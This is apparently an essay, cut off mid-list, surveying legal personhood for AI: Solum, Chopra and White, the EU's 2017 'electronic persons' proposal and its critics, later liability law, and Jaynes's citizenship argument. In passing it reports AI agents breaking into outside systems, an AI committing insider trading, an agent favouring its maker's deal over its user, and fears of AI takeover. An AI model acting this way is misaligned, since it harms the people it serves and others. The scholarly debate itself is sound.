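# Tyler L. Jaynes's Citizenship Argument in the Debate on Legal Personhood for AI

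## Legal persons, and two early arguments about AI: Solum, and Chopra and White

Tyler L. Jaynes's paper "Legal personhood for artificial intelligence: citizenship as the exception to the rule" appeared online in the journal *AI and Society* in 2019 and in print in 2020. Jaynes assumes that states will make machines citizens, as Saudi Arabia did with the robot Sophia in 2017, and asks what rights such machines would need. When the paper appeared, lawyers and philosophers had been arguing for decades over whether an AI could be a legal person. Jaynes's argument depends on the difference between being a legal person and being a citizen.

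### Persons and citizens

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, and legal personhood is the status of being one. (European texts often call this status "legal personality".) Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), describes two main groups: natural persons, who are human beings who have been born, and artificial persons, such as companies and states. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, mentions more unusual legal persons, such as Roman temples, ships that a court could find "guilty", and a family idol in India for which judges appointed a lawyer in a dispute over its custody. Many human beings, however, have lacked this status. Kurki's central examples are slaves and married women. Under the old common law, a wife's legal status largely merged into her husband's.

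Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that varies with the holder. It usually includes the ability to own property, to sue and to be sued. A company has these but cannot marry or go to prison. An infant has rights that somebody else must exercise, and nobody holds the infant responsible for anything. Kurki calls infants passive legal persons and adults of sound mind active ones. So the question of whether an AI should be a legal person does not need a single yes-or-no answer. Solum asks which rights and duties the AI could hold and which it ought to hold.

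Citizenship is membership of a state, with whatever rights and duties the state attaches to it. A French tourist in New York is a legal person there and can own things, sue a hotel and serve as a trustee, but is not a citizen and cannot vote. A company can also sue the hotel but cannot vote. The Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution distinguishes citizens from persons in the same way. Solum points out that one of its clauses protects the privileges of citizens only, while the clauses on due process and equal protection cover every person, including companies.

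A state could therefore make a machine a legal person without making it a citizen. It is much harder to see how a state could do the reverse, since citizenship consists of rights and duties, and something has to hold them.

### Solum's trustee

Solum, an American law professor whose essay Jaynes later drew on, wanted to apply the philosophers' debate about thinking machines to cases where the answer would have consequences. His essay presents two imaginary cases of this kind.

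In one scenario, Solum imagines software gradually taking over the work of a trustee, who holds property and manages it for other people, the beneficiaries, under terms set by the trust's founder. At first, a program places the investments, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return while a human trustee makes the decisions. Then the program becomes a better investor than people are, founders instruct their trustees to follow its advice, and one human ends up signing papers for thousands of trusts. Eventually a founder names the program itself as trustee, to save the human's fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement. American law already lets governments and companies serve as trustees, so a trustee need not be human, though companies have human directors.

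One objection concerns liability. A careless trustee owes compensation and a thieving one may go to prison, but a program has no money and no body to lock up. Solum answers that the program could carry insurance against careless losses, perhaps at a lower premium than a human would pay. Theft is harder, because insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing. Here the reply is that punishment exists to deter, and a program that cannot steal needs no deterring. Solum concedes that this works only for people who think deterrence is the whole point. Anyone who believes that punishment gives wrongdoers what they deserve, or teaches the public a lesson, will find the punishment of a program close to meaningless. (Companies raise much the same puzzle, and the law makes them persons anyway.)

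The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the program cannot steal. Solum weakens this assumption in a footnote, where he says that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information from other AIs. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, a 2016 essay that reruns both of Solum's thought experiments, instead argues that people have to use incentives to influence one another but can act on software directly, by altering it, cutting it off from the network or deleting it without a backup.

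The other objection is about judgment. In Solum's example, the founder orders the trustee to invest in bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and then a revolution breaks out. A court would tell a human trustee to stop, but a program that merely follows rules would keep buying as the price fell. Trustees must also be fair between beneficiaries, for example when the person who receives the income suddenly needs more, which would leave less for the person who will inherit the capital. They must also know when to settle a lawsuit. Careful drafting can make such cases rarer or provide for a human to step in, but then the program has to detect that something has gone wrong.

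Solum found no category of limited trustee in American law, so anyone allowed to run a simple trust may also run a complicated one. An AI would therefore need enough general competence to handle novelty, fairness and litigation. The law could instead create a limited role for AI, and Solum sees some advantage in that, provided someone can defend the trust when the first unexpected lawsuit arrives. Solum does not think that a human who stands by to take over would be the real trustee. If a friend runs a trust, with a lawyer due to take over if trouble arises, and none does, nobody afterwards says that the lawyer was the trustee all along.

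Whether a program could serve as a trustee depends only on whether it can do the work, not on what it feels or understands. In 1992 its ability to do so was speculative. Companies have since built agents that, as *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes, plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement, so it now looks as though a real court might have to decide the trustee case.

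### Solum's claimant

In Solum's other case, an AI goes to court on its own behalf. It claims that it is a person and that nobody can own it, because the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Solum sets aside the easier argument that such rights might benefit humans (for example, an AI with freedom of speech could produce useful information) and considers the harder case for granting them for the AI's own sake. The AI's demand for rights does not prove much, since anyone could write a program that prints it.

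One objection is that only human beings can have such rights. Solum replies that this depends on why humans have them. If humans have them because they think and feel, then we have to find out whether the AI does too. If humans have them simply because they are human, Solum admits to having no argument, only a strong intuition that slave owners reasoned the same way. Another objection is that AIs cleverer than people and effectively immortal might take over if they had legal rights. Solum answers that if the danger is real, people should not create such AIs in the first place. This answer helps little once someone has created them, and it does not address the possibility that the power to own property and bring lawsuits would add to the danger.

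Most of the discussion addresses variations on one objection, that persons have some special quality a machine can only imitate.

Solum briefly rejects the objection that AIs lack souls. Citizens disagree about religion, so courts must give reasons that all of them could accept, and a doctrine about who has a soul is not such a reason. He takes the objection that AIs lack consciousness more seriously, because a being that cannot experience its life as good or bad has no ends for rights to protect. He does not believe that pure reasoning can settle whether a machine could be conscious. As far as anyone knows, only brains have produced consciousness, which raises a presumption against the AI, but evidence could overcome it. At the imagined trial, the owner's lawyer calls the AI a zombie that only acts as if it were aware. The AI's lawyer answers that people could say the same of their neighbours,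 whose minds they cannot inspect either. Solum expects jurors to decide largely on their experience of AIs outside the courtroom.

Solum also considers intentionality, the philosophical term for the fact that thoughts and words are about something. The philosopher John Searle denied that a program could have it. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book, matching Chinese symbols by their shapes and passing out replies so good that people outside think he understands the language. He doesn't, and Searle held that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Solum responds mostly with a prediction that people who deal every day with AIs that seem to know and want things will talk about them in those terms, and that judges will have little patience with Searle's argument.

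Solum leaves open whether an AI could have feelings. Emotion may be a kind of computation, which a machine could perform, or it may depend on hormones that a machine lacks. An AI's choices would have causes, but so do human choices. On the account of free will that Solum finds most plausible, an action is free when it results from conscious reasoning and deliberation, and an AI's action might. A manufacturer could perhaps fit an AI with an override that forced it to obey. But if somebody invented an implant that did this to humans, nobody would conclude that humans in general were not persons.

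The last objection is that people make AIs and so own them. It borrows from John Locke, who held that people own the products of their labour. Solum points out that the same reasoning would let parents own their children. Locke avoided that result by crediting God with making children, but the result can be rejected without theology. If scientists assembled a human being from raw chemicals, that person would not be their slave. Whether an AI can be property therefore depends on whether it is a person, and the argument from ownership doesn't help settle that. Solum also quotes William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which an AI has Swiss citizenship while a company owns its basic software and the mainframe. Jaynes would later seriously consider a situation much like this, in which an AI is a citizen but does not own itself.

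Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human and tries to tell them apart. Solum would let lawyers bring up the result as evidence but would not make it the legal standard. Behaviour is good evidence, but it can mislead. If scientists worked out how brains produce consciousness, and it emerged that engineers had programmed an AI to show only the symptoms, that would probably decide the case against it. If the AI behaved in the right way and its underlying processes resembled those of the human mind, there would be very good reason to treat it as a person. But jurors can become familiar with AIs much faster than scientists can explain minds, so the jury Solum imagines might well have to decide on behaviour alone.

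### Chopra and White: contracts without a person

Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer at Britain's financial regulator, approached the subject through shopping contracts made by computer programs. A contract traditionally needs two parties who agree on terms and intend to be bound. But when a program chooses the terms by itself, its operator may not know that the contract exists, and the program cannot be a party because it is not a legal person. In *Artificial Agents* (2004), Chopra and White consider five possible answers to the question of who agreed to what.

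Courts can treat the program as a tool, so that everything it does counts as the operator's act. They can treat the operator as having made a standing offer to the world, as the owner of a vending machine does. They can ask what a reasonable outsider would take the operator to intend, whatever the operator actually intended. They can treat the program as a legal agent, which can bind another party, called the principal, by acting on the principal's behalf. Or they can make the program a legal person.

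A café owner might tell a purchasing program to buy up to 50 kilos of coffee a month, and the program might order 5,000. Chopra and White's analysis gives the following results for this order.

| Status of the program | Does the order bind the café? | Who else might pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | Yes, unless courts add a test of reasonableness | The program's designer, if the café can recover its loss there |
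| Means of making a standing offer, or of showing intent | Only if the seller could reasonably think the café would agree | Generally nobody, so the loss stays with the seller |
| Legal agent, not a person | Only if the café gave, or appeared to give, the authority | The designer, if the seller has a product liability claim |
| Legal person | Only if the café gave, or appeared to give, the authority | The program itself, which might in turn sue its designer |

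If the program had ordered 60 kilos, the seller would have had no reason for suspicion, and the café would most likely have to pay under every approach. The approaches give different results when the program makes a wild mistake. Treating the program as a legal person rather than a legal agent changes nothing for the café. It only lets the seller sue the program itself, which may have no money.

That is more or less why Chopra and White reject personhood as a solution to the contract problem. Other solutions are adequate, and people seldom rely on the right to sue an agent who lacked authority. It is also unclear how to count programs, since a swarm of communicating copies might be one entity or many. A public register of programs, like the register of companies, could settle that, but it might cost more than it is worth.

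Chopra and White find legal agency more promising. They answer the objection that an agent must be a person by pointing to Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. In English and American law, an agent needs no contract with the principal, who only has to be willing to be bound. Some doctrine would have to change, since an agent must be of sound mind and understand the act. Chopra and White expected courts to keep the tool approach for some time because it is convenient, and to see its unfairness only as programs became more independent.

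The agency approach remains useful. Kolt applies it to today's AI agents, as do Desai and Riedl (2026) in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. It also helps identify a problem that the coffee order does not show. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for under $500. The program finds it at $425 and at $450 but buys at $450 because the company behind the program has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's instructions, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

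### Dependent and independent persons

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White devote a chapter to personhood and distinguish two grades of it. A dependent legal person, such as a child or a company, needs others to act for it, while an independent one acts for itself. They conclude that an artificial agent could in principle qualify for either. Reviewers focused on this conclusion, and Chopra complained in *Artificial Agents and the Law* (2012) that readers had mistaken the book for a campaign for personhood. He and White had advised making programs legal agents now and leaving personhood until programs had a rich enough place in people's social and economic lives.

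Chopra and White's conditions are mostly practical. In the 2004 paper they ask whether the program can receive, hold and pay out money and stay solvent, and whether it would change its behaviour under threat of punishment. None of these is a strict requirement, since a company is a legal person and can act only through its human agents. The book's conclusion, which Chopra reprints at length in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)* (2013), adds costs and benefits, possible insurance or registration, and whether people can best make sense of the program by attributing beliefs and aims to it. On their view, legal personhood might come early, for convenience, while independent personality and full moral standing might have to wait for more sophisticated capacities.

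The list does not include consciousness. Chopra and White point out that the law denied personhood to slaves and wives who were fully conscious, and does not withdraw it from people who are asleep. They also doubt that a court would deny personhood to a well-behaved AI because of its internal architecture, which is the evidence Solum thought could be decisive. The history supports their account of what legal systems have done, but it is a less reliable guide to what legal systems should do, since one of the examples is slavery.

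Solum starts with what the AI itself can do. It would have to run a trust competently or, to have rights for its own sake, show that it has a mental life worth protecting. Chopra and White ask which legal status would be useful to the people who deal with the AI. An AI could satisfy all three authors and still belong to no state, in much the same position as a foreign company.

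## The European Parliament's electronic persons and the case against them

Solum, Chopra and White wrote mainly for other scholars, but in 2017 a legislature took up the idea. On 16 February, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots that suggested the most advanced of them might one day become "electronic persons". Members wanted to make sure that somebody, or something, would pay when a robot did harm, not to decide what robots deserve.

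### What the Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) has 68 paragraphs and an annex, and mentions electronic persons in one sub-paragraph, 59(f). There the Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider whether robots should eventually have a legal status of their own. The most advanced ones, at least, would then be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply wherever robots make their own decisions or deal independently with third parties.

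Electronic personhood was the last of six options, and the other five were more ordinary. One would have required producers or owners to buy insurance, as car owners do, and another would have set up a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. A third would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund or took out insurance together. The fourth was a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot. The fifth would have given each robot a number in a public register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the limits on liability and the names of the contributors. An electronic person with its own fund and an entry in the register would have resembled a small company.

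None of this was law. The Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons, as the law firm Dentons explained at the time. Members were also cautious, writing in paragraph 56 that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human. The annex listing what they wanted in a directive included compulsory insurance and a fund but not electronic persons. They also softened a recital in the legal affairs committee's motion, which had declared the ordinary liability rules insufficient for autonomous robots. In the adopted text they only questioned whether those rules are sufficient, although another recital still states that traditional rules will not suffice once a robot can take autonomous decisions.

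### The liability gap

A liability gap arises when an autonomous system harms someone who cannot readily hold any person responsible. Members of the Parliament expected self-learning robots to create such gaps.

Suppose a care home buys a robot that helps residents out of bed and keeps learning after delivery. Over several months it learns that residents get up sooner if it starts lifting before they grip the rail. One morning a resident falls and breaks a hip. The robot worked as its designers intended when it left the factory. The staff followed the manual, and nobody at the care home or the manufacturer foresaw what the robot would learn.

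A court looking for fault would ask whether some human could have foreseen the harm and avoided it, and here perhaps nobody could. The resident's other route in 2017 was the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which required an injured person to prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. The Parliament took that directive to cover only manufacturing defects, and this robot had none. (That reading was probably too narrow. Under the 1985 directive a product was defective if it was less safe than people could reasonably expect, which can include a badly designed one.)

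The gap is also narrower than the Parliament suggested. The Parliament itself acknowledges in its recitals that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of fault. If a country makes care homes liable for whatever their robots do, the resident can sue the home whether or not anyone foresaw the harm. On this view, the resident goes uncompensated because legislators have not decided who should bear the loss, which they can do without giving the robot legal status.

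The Parliament saw a similar problem with contracts. It thought the traditional rules no longer apply when machines choose their own trading partners and negotiate terms. Thirteen years earlier, Chopra and White had described several ways to handle that problem, most of which did not involve making the program a legal person.

### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant answered the Parliament within the year, in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They begin by conceding that a legislature could make robots legal persons. In their view, legal personhood is a fiction in which lawmakers agree to treat something as a person because it is useful to do so, whatever the thing is really like. In 1930, for example, a group of states set up the Bank for International Settlements as a company with shares and made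 it a person under international law by treaty. Some of those involved doubted that this was possible, so the states also gave it a status in Swiss law. Arbitrators were still working out its legal nature in 2002.

Like Solum, the authors want lawmakers to consider each right and duty separately. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody could own it. American companies have most constitutional rights, but they cannot refuse to incriminate themselves at a criminal trial. The Parliament had named one duty, to pay for damage, and no rights.

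A legal right needs someone to enforce it. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and they have had some effect because anyone in the country can sue on nature's behalf. In 2011, private citizens sued to stop a provincial government from expanding a road that was damaging a watershed. Legal duties need enforcement too. The International Court of Justice advised in the 1940s that the United Nations could bring legal claims, but people the UN harms still have no reliable way to sue it. The authors fear that robots would end up in much the same position, able to sue people who could not effectively sue them.

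These authors think that whether a legislature should create such a person depends on what a legal system is for. In their view, it should serve the material interests of the persons it already recognises and enforce any sufficiently weighty moral rights. If humans and another kind of entity have equally weighty moral rights that conflict, they think the humans should win. They admit that this is speciesism and defend it as a mild version.

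Robots with moral rights would therefore have some claim on the law, but the authors doubt that any exist. Philosophers disagree about what gives anything moral rights, and the robots of 2017 would have failed any plausible test. If engineers learned to build robots that would pass, society could forbid building them, as with human cloning, or keep them out of commerce. Like Solum's answer to the fear of an AI takeover, this offers little guidance once somebody has built such a robot. Jaynes, whose paper replies to theirs, starts from a world in which states have already admitted the machines.

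Of the practical problems, the authors worry most that people would use robots to escape their own liabilities. Their best precedent is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The Council ran up debts and could not pay them after the price of tin collapsed. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the creditors had contracted with the Council and could not recover their money from its member states.

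Courts sometimes look past an artificial person to the people behind it, which lawyers call piercing the veil. An arbitral tribunal did something similar in 1926 for the Cayuga, whose tribe was a legal person in New York but not in international law, by dealing with its members as individuals. A treaty required that tribunal to apply principles of equity, but the judges in the tin case found no rule that let them look past the artificial person. Even where the law allows veil-piercing, courts are reluctant to use it.

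Piercing the veil would be useless against a robot that nobody directs once it is running, because nobody would be behind the veil. Someone would have to represent the robot in court. The robot might have a bank account, but its victims could get nothing more once the money ran out. A human who cannot pay can still apologise or go to prison, but neither means much for a robot.

Bryson and her co-authors conclude that purely synthetic entities should never become persons, "either in law or fact", and some American states have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. But "never" is stronger than the paper's argument supports, because Bryson and her co-authors also allow that very careful planning might produce ways of holding robots to their obligations. Legal personhood would then have fewer drawbacks, and lawmakers would have to weigh the matter again.

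### Companies, assets and insurance

An obvious reply is that companies shield their owners too. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and legislators accept this because it encourages investment. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer who spoke to Delcker for *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (2018), wanted robots to have the kind of legal personality companies have. Supporters also suggested compulsory insurance, which a robot's accumulated wealth could help fund.

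In a later blog post, Bryson answers that corporate personhood works only to the extent that the humans who control a company suffer when it does wrong. Bryson argues that law keeps order mainly by deterring people, and that nothing a court can impose will matter to an AI. A programmer can easily make a machine print "Don't put me in jail!" but cannot give it a human's dread of losing years of a short life. So whoever chooses to let the AI run by itself should face the fine or the prison sentence. Bryson would also require developers to document how they built and trained the system, and to keep logs of its decisions, so that courts have evidence against the humans.

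This is a good argument for keeping a human answerable, but it doesn't fully refute the comparison with companies. The people in charge of a failed company often lose little, and this is legal. An owner who wants to avoid liability can often do so already by putting the robot into a subsidiary with almost no money. An electronic person might be a worse shell than a company because it would have no directors, but empty shells are already a problem.

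Requiring electronic persons to hold assets or insurance deals more directly with the worry that their accounts will be empty. Suppose every electronic person must have €1 million of cover. If the lifting robot injures a resident and the damages are €200,000, the resident is paid in full. If the robot starts a fire that does €3 million of damage, the victims are €2 million short. The robot's personhood makes no difference to them if they can sue the owner for the rest, but if they can't, it saves the owner €2 million at their expense.

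The owner or the manufacturer would usually pay the premiums, and because a dangerous robot would cost more to insure, they would have a reason to make it safer. This arrangement is sensible, but the Parliament had listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as separate options, and neither requires an electronic person. (It had also listed limited liability separately, so lawmakers could create the liability shield that Bryson and her co-authors feared without making any robot a person.) Good insurance therefore resolves much of their objection about compensation, but it also removes most of the reason for the proposal.

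Personhood might still help with a robot that has no owner, since a victim could claim directly against the robot and its insurer. But the Parliament's proposal was not really about such robots. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who wrote the report behind the resolution, told Delcker that the aim was to ensure a robot always remained a machine with a human backing it.

### The open letter and Delvaux's defence

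Like Bryson and her co-authors, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, opposed electronic persons. In spring 2018 she organised an open letter asking the Commission not to create them. Delcker counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, among them computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. By 8 June there were 257, according to the RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). In that post, an academic who attended a seminar on the letter at Utrecht University explains the decision to sign it.

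The signatories rejected the claim that nobody could prove liability for what self-learning robots do. They thought it overestimated the abilities of even the most advanced robots and drew too much on science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person could serve as a model. A robot modelled on a natural person would have human rights. The passage quoted in De Maesschalck's *Eurocrats slammed for wanting to give rights to robots* includes the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship among them. The signatories believed that giving a robot these rights would conflict with European human rights law. A robot modelled on a company would need humans to represent and direct it, and the signatories said that a robot has none.

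The human rights objection does not address the Parliament's actual proposal, which was a duty to pay and included nothing about dignity or wages. The objection also implies that personhood would bring citizenship, which it need not. The objection about companies is better, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter. If a responsible manufacturer or owner can always be found, a human is available to represent the robot. The stronger complaint is that this human would then bear less responsibility. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, called the Parliament's position a "slimy" way for them to avoid it.

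Speakers at the Utrecht seminar raised two further difficulties. Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of legal person, since its powers in this area come from the need to keep the internal market working. Others questioned the Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions independently of external control, because people build robots and, at the time, investigators could still trace the human role in a robot's actions.

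In Hansens's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, Delvaux defended the resolution by saying that the Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the consequences of a legal status, and that the experts had read only part of her report. She preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it. She told Delcker that she was not sure electronic personality was a good idea, but that she was increasingly convinced that existing law could not cope with self-learning machines. She had mainly wanted to start a public debate.

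### What the EU did instead

The Parliament itself dropped the idea within four years. Its October 2020 resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, declared it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. Members adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

Members still thought AI could make it very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a harm to a specific human decision. But harm from an AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it, so the law can hold the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable without tracing the decision. For high-risk systems, members wanted strict liability for operators, both those who run the system and benefit from it and those who continuously supply its data and essential support. A victim such as the care home resident could recover the full amount from either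 operator without having to work out who taught the robot to lift too early. The operators could then settle their shares between themselves.

The Commission proposed something weaker, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, explains that courts would have presumed a causal link in some cases unless the defendant rebutted it, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

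The main change that survived is the European Union's revised law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August 2026, and twelve others had drafts.

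Suppose that the lifting robot goes on sale in 2027. Software now counts as a product, and a court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider its ability to keep learning. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was software the manufacturer still controlled. If the technology is so complex that the resident would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, the court must presume one if the resident shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

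The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, and is likely to do so when a robot has learned something unforeseen. Member states may exclude this defence. Reed Smith expects Finland to exclude it and Germany to keep it, so the victim of the same fall might be compensated in Helsinki but not in Berlin. Some of the liability gap also remains when the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, because states may compensate the victim through a special scheme but do not have to.

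Liability for AI became a political issue again in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the new directive, only human beings can claim compensation, and a developer is not liable for a product that it never put on the market or into service, so the directive may be of little help to a business that an agent attacks during testing. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintained that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability act and Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, accused them of living on a different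 planet. Both sides were arguing about the liability of AI companies, and electronic persons were no longer part of the debate.

Bryson's position has hardened since the 2017 paper, which was less categorical about what engineers might build. *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a short, more recent letter, replies to a correspondent who had raised a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. In it, Bryson wrote that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, and that giving any artefact legal personhood would therefore break justice and democracy. The letter gives no argument for the first claim.

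It also makes an argument that doesn't depend on that claim. Because people can manufacture artefacts and copy them quickly, any responsibility given to artefacts would become "a vector of power for capital". For the electronic persons of 2017, which would have had a duty to pay damages and perhaps some property to pay them with, the main result would be more empty shells. The danger is greater if the machine is also a citizen and can vote, because a company that can make a million copies could outvote a large city.

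## Jaynes's 2020 paper: the rights of a machine that is already a citizen

Eight months after the European Parliament suggested a legal status of "electronic persons" for robots, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot a citizen. On 25 October 2017, Andrew Ross Sorkin moderated a panel at an investment conference in Riyadh with Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. According to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship*, Sorkin told the robot he had just learned of its citizenship, and it thanked the kingdom.

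Dezeen, a design magazine, reported that it was unclear whether Sophia would have the same rights as human citizens or whether Saudi Arabia would create a separate system for robots. According to WEE Portal (2017), Saud Qahtani, an adviser to the royal court, called the robot's nationality and passport a symbolic gesture to present Neom, a planned $500 billion city. DW reported that people on social media mocked the decision because the robot might have more rights than Saudi women. Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* (2018) argues more generally that citizenship implies basic individual rights and some notion of personhood, which officials in Riyadh seemed not to have understood.

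No other state appears to have made a machine a citizen since. Tokyo gave "residency" to a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy, but residency in a city is not citizenship. In June 2026, Argentina's government asked Congress to recognise companies run entirely by AI, according to The News International's *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal* (2026). Such a company would be a legal person but not a citizen. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have laws that forbid recognising AI as a legal person, which Liebman (2026) calls nonpersonhood statutes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*.

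Jaynes's *Legal personhood for artificial intelligence* (2020) treats the Saudi grant of citizenship as the start of a worldwide trend. Jaynes calls the machines that would benefit "non-biological intelligences" (NBIs). The term covers computer-based intelligence, any intelligence from beyond Earth and, at times, people with bionic implants.

### Consciousness and the Turing test

Jaynes begins by rejecting two tests that a machine might have to pass to get rights. One is consciousness. Jaynes argues that each person's conscious experience is unique to that person and that other animals perceive a world alien to humans, so nobody is likely to produce a settled definition of consciousness for machines. Jaynes therefore calls it a "capricious standard". The argument is a good reason to expect the test to be hard to apply, but consciousness could be hard to detect and still matter a great deal.

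Jaynes cites Solum as making consciousness a precondition of personhood, which is partly right. Solum does think consciousness matters when an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake. But when an AI would only serve as a trustee, Solum says that asking about its inner mental life is "simply not a useful question". Even in the constitutional case, Solum would accept evidence that doesn't depend on an agreed definition of consciousness, which Jaynes thinks is out of reach.

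Jaynes objects to the other test, Turing's, because it biases examiners by telling them that one of the candidates is not human, and because a human might answer the questions about emotion wrongly. Jaynes thinks it would be better to watch a machine deal with many different people, for example as a university lecturer or a shop assistant. This is close to how Solum expected jurors to decide. However, Jaynes adds that privacy law would require everyone on film to sign a waiver, which would defeat the purpose.

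But Jaynes later relies on the Turing test, arguing in a footnote that a machine able to pass it could also defend its own rights. Jaynes reasons that passing would require the machine to imitate human gestures and tones of voice, which it could not do without thinking somewhat as humans do. Turing's test uses only typed messages, however, so a machine could pass without making any gestures.

### Stone's conditions and the comparison with slavery

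Having set consciousness aside, Jaynes takes his account of what can hold rights from environmental law. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. On Stone's account, an entity has a legal right only if some public authority is prepared to review actions that conflict with it. The entity must also be able to start legal proceedings, the court must take injury to it into account, and the remedy must benefit it.

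Stone illustrates the last condition with a polluted stream. Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to the stream each year, and the landowners downstream lose $3,000. If the landowners sue and win, they receive $3,000, and nothing goes toward repairing the stream. The factory may find it cheaper to pay them every year than to stop polluting. Stone wanted courts to appoint guardians who could sue on the stream's behalf and have the money spent on repairing it.

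Jaynes thinks that a citizen machine would meet all four conditions. If somebody deprived it of a right, it could argue its own case. Courts might be slow to recognise its injuries, but they could do so sooner if they treated it like a child born into slavery on a plantation. Because the machine could recognise the damage, a successful lawsuit would benefit it.

The last step doesn't work, because Stone's conditions are about how a legal system treats something, not how intelligent it is. Suppose a vandal wrecks the server a citizen machine runs on, and a court awards $50,000 for the damage. If a company owns the server, the company gets the money, however well the machine understands what happened. A stream with a guardian could meet Stone's conditions, while a highly intelligent machine would fail them in a country whose courts ignored it. Jaynes also credits Stone with saying that computers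 could have rights once society was ready. But in the footnote Jaynes cites, Stone only trusts readers to see where the analysis would apply to "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

Stone's essay also uses slavery as an example, but for a narrower purpose. He imagines one society in which a master can sue a person who beats his slave and recover the slave's lost market value. In another, the slave can sue and recover damages for pain and suffering. Both societies condone slavery, but only the second treats the slave as a holder of rights. A lawmaker could likewise distinguish damage to a machine from loss to its owner without assuming that the machine resembles a slave in any other way.

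Jaynes also wants the comparison with enslaved people to persuade a court that a machine can suffer harm. The strongest objection is that nobody had an honest reason to doubt that enslaved people could suffer harm. Stone quotes a Virginia court that in 1858 struck down part of a will because it let the dead owner's slaves choose between freedom and public sale. The court held that a slave was "not a person, but a thing" and had no legal capacity to choose, although whoever wrote the will knew that the slaves could choose.

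Slave law denied plain facts about human beings for the benefit of slaveholders. People disagree about whether a machine is someone who can be harmed, and the comparison with slavery assumes that it is. The comparison is especially weak in Jaynes's argument because Jaynes also says that machines cannot feel as humans do and that courts need not decide whether they are conscious. The history of slavery is a good reason to distrust owners who say that their property has no interests, but a court cannot use it to determine which machines have interests.

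### The eight rights

Jaynes would protect only systems whose hardware and software let them develop code beyond what their human author intended. Once a system has rewritten itself, the author may be unable to tell which instructions the system wrote, and therefore who is responsible for what it does. Courts could still make the owner pay. Jaynes objects that they would then never examine whether the machine had acted on its own, and might convict an owner who had not intended what it did.

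The threshold may be too low. Jaynes gives the example of genetic programming, in which a computer produces many candidate programs, combines the more successful ones and repeats the process. Such software might find a way of sorting parcels that its author never imagined, but few people would think this gave it a right to life.

The requirement that an NBI write its own code may also exclude Sophia. Jaynes expects Sophia to become the baseline for judging other NBIs because it was the first to become a citizen, but offers no evidence that Sophia writes its own code. If it doesn't, Sophia would have none of the rights that Jaynes proposes, even though it is the world's only machine citizen.

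Jaynes presents the list as an example and expects lawmakers to add to it. In paraphrase, an NBI would have the right to:

1. express itself, with its observations and opinions counting as its own and having the same value as a human's;
2. life, liberty and the security of its body;
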